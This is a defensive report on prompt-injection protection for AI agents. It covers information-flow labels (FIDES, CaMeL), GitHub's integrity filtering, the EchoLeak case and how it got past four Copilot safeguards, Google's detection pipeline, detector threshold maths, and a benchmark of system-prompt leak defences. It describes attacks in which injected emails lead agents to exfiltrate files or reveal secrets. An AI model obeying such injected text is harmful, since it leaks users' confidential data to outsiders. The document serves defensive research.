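Provenance checks aren't designed to catch false statements from honest sources. If a company's travel department forgets to update its page on hotel limits, the page's provenance is still valid but the figure is wrong. The NSA guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, signed metadata recording who made a media file and how they edited it. Content credentials help establish where a file came from but can't show that its content is true.

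### Trusting authors instead of sites

Trust scores for whole websites fail on pages where strangers can write. A comment under a well-known newspaper's article would get the newspaper's score, and a bug report on a respected software project would get the project's score. One solution is to record who wrote each item.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, filters the content that AI agents read when they work on those projects. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes levels of trust that depend on the author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has accepted the content. Code that a maintainer has merged into the main version ranks highest, followed by contributions from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then those from other contributors, and finally those from users with no history. The project sets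 a minimum level for each agent. According to GitHub, a gateway between the agent and the site removes everything below that level before it reaches the model and logs what it removed.

An agent that reviews code can use the filter's highest level, which blocks strangers' comments, but an agent that sorts incoming bug reports has to read what strangers write. Maintainers can raise an individual report's level with a label or an emoji reaction, which puts a person back into the process. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will pass whatever the attacker posts.

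### Information-flow labels for agents

An agent that has to read untrusted text can still be limited in what it does afterwards. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them through every step of the work. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system of this kind called FIDES. Its integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and its confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When an agent combines two items, x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and

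readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

where ∩ keeps only the people on both lists. A summary of ten trusted files and one stranger's email is therefore untrusted. Because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input affected a model's answer, the answer takes the strictest labels of everything the model has read.

Before each tool call, ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues use two main rules: a consequential action, such as a payment, must depend only on trusted data, and information may go only to people allowed to read it.

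Suppose Ana asks an assistant to summarise her new email. In one message, an outsider called Leo asks for a contract from Ana's files. Only Ana and her colleague Ben may read the contract. In the worst case, the model obeys Leo.

| Step | Integrity of the conversation | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The assistant reads Leo's email | Untrusted | Ana, Leo |
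| The assistant opens the contract | Untrusted | Ana |
| The assistant tries to send the contract to Leo | Policy blocks the call | – |

The call breaks both rules, since it depends on untrusted text and Leo isn't allowed to read the contract. The wording of Leo's email doesn't affect how the policy applies, so disguising the request as routine business wouldn't help him.

Now suppose Ben emails Ana to ask for the same contract, and Ana tells the assistant to deal with his message. If the operator treats all email as untrusted, the first rule blocks this request too, even though Ben is allowed to read the contract. The operator could mark colleagues' email as trusted, but then an attacker who took over Ben's account could give the assistant orders. If the operator enforced only the second rule, Ben would get the contract and Leo wouldn't, but an injection could still cause harm that doesn't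 involve disclosure, such as deleting a file.

FIDES is designed to avoid some of these refusals by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. It stores the text in a variable, and the main model is given only the variable's name. If Ana says, "Send Ben the contract with a summary of Leo's email", the action, the file and the recipient all come from Ana. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary, and the system inserts it without passing it to the main model. If the next step depends on the email, the second model can answer yes or no, or choose from a fixed list. A policy may allow the main model to act on such an answer, because one word leaves almost no room for an instruction.

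Leo can still influence the result. His email might make the second model write an empty summary or give the wrong yes-or-no answer.

### FIDES and CaMeL in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces with GPT-4o. The table shows how many injections succeeded, after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

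| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo injection used it, so the labels were right for every attack in the test. An operator has no list of the fields that attackers will use. The result shows that the policy works when the labels are correct, but not how often they would be correct in a real company. The corrected counts also leave out actions that the policy permitted and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer.

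The policy's main drawback is that untrusted labels spread. Once the ordinary agent reads a message, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy then forbids most useful actions. Its average completion rate across the four workplaces fell from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50% by hiding untrusted text, and its lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

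Some tasks conflict with the policy. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, such as instructions in a file it has to follow. Labels also don't prevent ordinary mistakes. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. It saw only trusted amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

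CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), separates the plan from the data more strictly. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), it isolates the order of the agent's actions from outside content and restricts how that content can affect those actions. A custom interpreter runs the agent's plan, tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags at each tool call.

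*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent. Its completion rate is much higher than FIDES's, but the two systems used different models and policies, so the figures don't show which design is better.

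CaMeL's threat model excludes text that only misleads the reader, such as a poisoned document that produces a false summary. Its developers also found that information can leak even when no rule is broken. For example, an attacker might learn a secret from whether the program stops with an error. FIDES has a similar gap, because someone who can see the order of an agent's tool calls may be able to infer what the agent read.

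### Adaptive attacks on the policy

Both systems' security results come from fixed attacks. Many text detectors also looked strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues tested them with adaptive ones. Rewording an injection doesn't change its label, so an attacker would have to find a mislabelled source, achieve the goal through permitted actions or persuade the user to approve the call. That is probably harder than getting past a classifier, but there is little direct evidence.

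Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent-security tools, tested a related system called Progent. It limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, but doesn't track where data came from. A language model writes and updates the limits. In tests on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three AgentDojo workplaces, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to make the model that sets the limits permit the malicious action succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

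The researchers note that disguising the action as harmless may also have made the agent less likely to perform it, so the low rate could reflect a weak attack. They used one hand-written template and no automated search. In one of the three workplaces, attacks never succeeded even without Progent. With the defence, the agent completed 27% of tasks under attack, down from 45%.

### Deployments in 2026

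Microsoft has begun to offer information-flow control to developers. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, included FIDES as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI, which so far enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools. GitHub's agent workflows track where private data goes but don't yet stop it from leaking.

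Agent Framework treats a tool's output as trusted and public by default. If a developer forgets to label the output of a tool that reads web pages, an injection in those pages would enter with a trusted label. But once an untrusted item enters the conversation, the framework treats everything after it as untrusted unless the developer removes the item. Microsoft is considering narrower labels for this reason.

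When a call breaks the policy, the framework can ask the user to approve it instead of blocking it. This lets legitimate requests like Ben's go through, but people who see many such prompts may start to approve them without reading. An attacker can also try to make the request look reasonable to the user.

Labels assigned by a simple rule will sometimes be wrong, even if everything is labeled. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its site labels content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. If an employee copies a customer's email into a private project, the server labels any injection in the email as trusted.

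## How a published attack becomes a deployed detection

Before an operator can add a newly published attack to a detector, someone has to reproduce the attack, work out what else it could look like, write a rule or retrain a model, and find out how much harmless text the result would flag. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other office applications.

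### Disclosure and missing identifiers

Researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish after the vendor has fixed it. Until publication, other operators have no sample to test. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of vendors offered no channel for reporting flaws. Policies accepted prompt injection less consistently (71%) than flaws described in traditional security terms (90%).

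Security teams track ordinary software flaws through CVE identifiers, entries in a public catalogue that scanners can search. Prompt injections often don't get one. OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub each paid the researcher Aonan Guan for finding injection flaws in coding agents, but that none assigned an identifier or published an advisory. People still running older versions may never learn of the risk.

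Whether a flaw gets an identifier also varies from case to case. After researchers presented other coding-agent flaws at the Black Hat conference in 2026, Anthropic did assign an identifier, while Google and OpenAI changed their products or documentation, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the catalogue, mention a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers.

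A second catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration, sorts flaws by type. In mid-November 2026, its class for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, listed only 29 records. Under the guidance for that class, an indirect injection may belong elsewhere. Microsoft filed EchoLeak, one of the best-documented cases, under a general class for injection flaws, so a team that searched the prompt injection class for examples would miss it.

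### EchoLeak from report to fix

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. An outsider could obtain confidential data from Copilot by sending a single email, without the user clicking on anything. The dates below come from Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*; Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*; and the GCVE vulnerability record (2025).

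| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The security company Aim Security finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the identifier CVE-2025-32711 |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May | Further problems come to light, and Microsoft deploys a fix on its servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim Security publish the flaw |
| 14 June | The US agency CISA records its exploitation status as "none" |

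*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, which Ravia (2025) wrote for Aim Security, describes how the attack got past four safeguards that Microsoft had deployed: a prompt-injection classifier, a filter that removes outside links from answers, a browser policy that limits which sites a page can load content from, and the references Copilot normally gives to its sources. Ravia attributes the classifier's weakness partly to a shortage of good examples of real injections to train on.

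Microsoft said in its disclosure that attackers had not exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim Security knew of no affected customers.

Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was at the very high end for a fix. It took that long partly because Microsoft had to bring in the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Aim Security's researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. The dates show how long the fix took, but not whether or when Microsoft's classifier began to detect the email.

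### Reproducing the attack

Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Its staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, sort it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team.

Reproduction can be slow because a model may respond differently each time. If an attack works on one attempt in 20, a tester needs 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. GitHub first said it could not reproduce Guan's attack, but later paid a reward for it. Reproduction is harder for outsiders because they usually can't see the vendor's instructions to the model or its other filters.

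A report that gives only the model's name may not contain enough information to repeat the attack, because success can depend on the exact version. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) ran 16 prompt-based attacks on dated versions of OpenAI's models and found meaningful differences in attack success between versions of the same model, especially GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models also seemed more vulnerable after heavy compression.

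The number of reports adds to the delay. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants described growing numbers of duplicates, false positives and invented findings from people using AI to look for flaws. They said automation had helped only to a limited extent. The forum covered all kinds of software, so these accounts don't show how much of the extra work comes from reports of prompt injection.

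### Variants and harmless look-alikes

One example isn't enough to train a classifier, so Google uses a system called Simula to generate variants of each catalogued attack. Gavish reports that this workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%, but more data doesn't necessarily improve recall.

A variant must also still work as an attack, or the detector may learn to flag harmless text. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one way to test this. An agent has access to a fictitious conversation containing private details, and the user asks it to summarize an email that the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the details to the attacker. Google repeats the test with many different conversations, so an injection has to work without its author knowing the private details.

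Harmless look-alikes are harder to collect because the most useful ones are genuine emails and documents that contain instructions, and these are often confidential. Perplexity's researchers had to rewrite the pages in their benchmark to protect privacy. Artificial examples are easier to obtain but can be a poor substitute. The ones Shire and Kim used hardly reduced false alarms on prompts from public collections. Gavish does not describe how Google collects its harmless examples.

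### Writing a rule or retraining a model

Google updates some defences faster than others. Staff can most quickly change a central set of policies, by adding a regular expression, restricting a web address or requiring the user to confirm an action. Gavish calls these point fixes and says they are faster than updating a model. Staff also revise the written instructions for model judges and retrain the classifiers on the new variants. Google also trains Gemini itself to ignore injected instructions.

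A narrow rule can block the published wording while the slower work of retraining continues. The rule may do little against variants, so retraining is still necessary.

Google keeps some of the synthetic attacks out of training to test the retrained classifier. If a team generates 1,000 variants of one attack and trains on 800, the other 200 will closely resemble what the classifier has already learned. A harder test would keep every variant of some attacks out of training.

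Google then simulates attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the updated defence, to measure what the update adds to existing protection. Gavish gives no recall, false-positive rate or time for any step, so the account describes how Google organises the work but not how fast or effective it is.

### The silent trial and the threshold

Before a new detector blocks anything, a team can run it silently on live traffic and record what it flags. If attacks are rare, nearly all of these flags are false alarms, so the share of inputs flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. The team learns little about recall unless it inserts test attacks.

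Such a trial takes longest for small services. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a team needs about 100,000 harmless inputs to collect 100 false alarms, and a small company's assistant might take months to receive that many. Someone also has to examine the flagged text, which may include private emails that the team has no permission to read.

The team can then choose a threshold from the scores of harmless inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets thresholds this way for Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, and keeps each one fixed across attacks.

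The harmless inputs used to set the threshold have to resemble the product's own traffic, or the threshold may cause far more false alarms than intended, as it did for Tehabsim and colleagues. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with a backdoor detector whose scores for clean inputs shifted between chat, mathematics, coding and summarisation. Inputs with a trigger still scored far below clean ones on average in all four, so the scores remained useful, but no single threshold fit every task. Summarisation was the hardest, with an AUROC of 0.874. The paper recommends resetting the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each task.

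A detector that isn't accurate enough to block inputs may still be useful for choosing which ones to examine further. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* recommends testing whether a detector's scores are adequate for either purpose.

### Combining two detectors

In a two-stage system, a detector that needs little compute screens every input, and a slower one checks only the inputs it flags. Google's Gemini probes use a similar arrangement, passing uncertain cases to a larger model.

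Suppose the cheap screen has a false-positive rate of 5%, and the slower check wrongly upholds 4% of those false alarms. Out of 100,000 harmless inputs, the screen flags 5,000 and the second check upholds 200. The overall false-positive rate is

0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 0.2%

If the slower check takes one second per input, it needs about 1.4 hours for the 5,000 flagged inputs, compared with 28 hours for all 100,000. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, most alarms would still be false.

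The second check also reduces recall, because the system now flags an attack only if both stages do:

overall recall = share the screen catches × share of those that the second check upholds

When a fast screen sends only the inputs it flags to a slower check, overall recall is the share of attacks the screen flags multiplied by the share of those the check confirms. If both shares are 90%, overall recall is 81%. The second share has to be measured on attacks the screen has flagged, since a result on a different collection may not apply to them. If an adaptive attacker gets past the screen, the slower check never runs on that attack.

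The 4% likewise applies only to the screen's false alarms, whereas a published false-positive rate normally covers all the harmless inputs in a test. The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose the second detector flags 4% of all harmless inputs. If its mistakes are independent of the screen's, the overall rate is again 0.2%. But if both detectors tend to flag the same harmless text, such as articles about prompt injection, every input the second one wrongly flags may be among the 5% that the screen flags. In that case the overall rate is 4%, 20 times as high.

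An operator could instead run both detectors on every input and raise an alarm if either one flags it. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming that each detector has 90% recall and that their false-positive rates on all harmless inputs are 5% and 4%.

| | Alarm only if both flag: recall | Alarm only if both flag: FPR | Alarm if either flags: recall | Alarm if either flags: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
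| Unrelated mistakes | 81% | 0.2% | 99% | 8.8% |
| Same mistakes, as far as possible | 90% | 4% | 90% | 5% |

When both detectors must agree to raise an alarm, shared false alarms remove most of the benefit of the second detector. Shared misses raise overall recall here, because the second detector no longer rejects attacks that the first has caught. When either detector can raise the alarm alone, the second adds no recall if it misses the same attacks as the first.

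The operator can tell which case applies by running both detectors on the same inputs and counting how often both are wrong. Detectors that use different evidence, such as the wording of a document and the agent's tool calls, are less likely to share mistakes. A third option is to sum weighted scores so that several weak signs can together raise an alarm, but choosing the weights requires labelled attacks.

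### Release, monitoring and retirement

A vendor that runs its product on its own servers can update every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. If customers install the software themselves, old versions can stay in use long after an update is released.

Changes to a model can make earlier tests out of date. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to test resistance to harmful requests. Resistance improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. The models also had different weak points. According to the study, operators can't safely rely on one version's assessment for the next.

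Old attacks may also fail on new models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attacks that got harmful content from one generation of Google's Gemma models worked on another only 1.4–7.9% of the time. Both studies concern jailbreaks, and injections might transfer more readily. If they don't, a detector could keep its high recall on an old collection of attacks while missing the ones that work on the current model.

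*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends treating each model update as a security event and repeating the tests afterward. It gives similar advice for retrieval collections, because new documents may contain poisoned text or expose information to the wrong users.

The team can consider retiring a rule that no longer catches anything but still causes false alarms. It should keep the attack the rule was written to detect, because a later model may be vulnerable to it again. Rerunning stored attacks at each update takes much less work than reproducing them from scratch.

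### Nine defences against a leak

Some checks need little of this work because they don't have to recognise the attack. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested nine configurations for protecting secrets in a system prompt (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

The system prompt contained three secrets, including an access token. An automated attacker sent ten requests per round and revised them based on the answers. The attacker and the target ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by looking for exact copies of the secrets (0.30 each), the assistant's name (0.10) or runs of at least seven words from the prompt (0.05 each). They rated scores of 0.9 or more as critical.

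| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input screening by phrase rules and a model judge | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| System prompt ranked above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | None in 500 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All defences | None in 500 |

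The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks an answer containing text from the system prompt. Only the two configurations with this filter leaked nothing, over a reported 15,000 attacks. That number is uncertain, because the described three runs per configuration, with 5,000 attacks per run, would total 30,000.

Short tests were misleading. In the first 25 rounds, the defence with security rules at both ends leaked in 0.4% of cases and its worst score was 0.05, but by round 277 its worst score had risen to 0.95.

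The input screen failed first even though it had two layers, so some successful attacks got past both the phrase rules and the judge. The judge ran on the same model as the target, so a request that worked on one may have been more likely to work on the other.

The filter got a perfect result partly because the scoring searches for exact copies of text, much as the filter does. If the model translated or encoded a secret, the filter could let the answer through and the scoring would record no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It can be large, since CanaryRAG missed most requests for disguised output when it checked only the answer. The test also used only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the filter would block a legitimate answer.

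The other defences worked better together than their individual results suggest. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10. Revealing one of the three secrets word for word would have scored 0.30, so no attack did this.

### Known secrets and harmful actions

A filter that guards a known secret has a short list of things to look for, which stays the same however the attacker words the request. False alarms are also unlikely if the secret is random. A key of 20 random letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so a harmless answer will practically never contain it by chance.

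No such list exists for harmful actions. An agent that pays a supplier's invoice uses the same tool and the same kind of arguments whether the invoice is genuine or an attacker planted it. To tell the two apart, a detector needs information about what the user wanted, whether the company owes the money and who supplied the account number. An operator can cover part of this with a list of approved accounts, but the agent then can't pay a new supplier until someone adds the account, and an attacker can still cause harm through actions the list allows.

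It is safer to keep secrets out of the prompt. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping credentials in a separate program that performs the sensitive operation when the model calls it. The model then has no credential to reveal, in plain text or in code, although an injection could still make it call the program.
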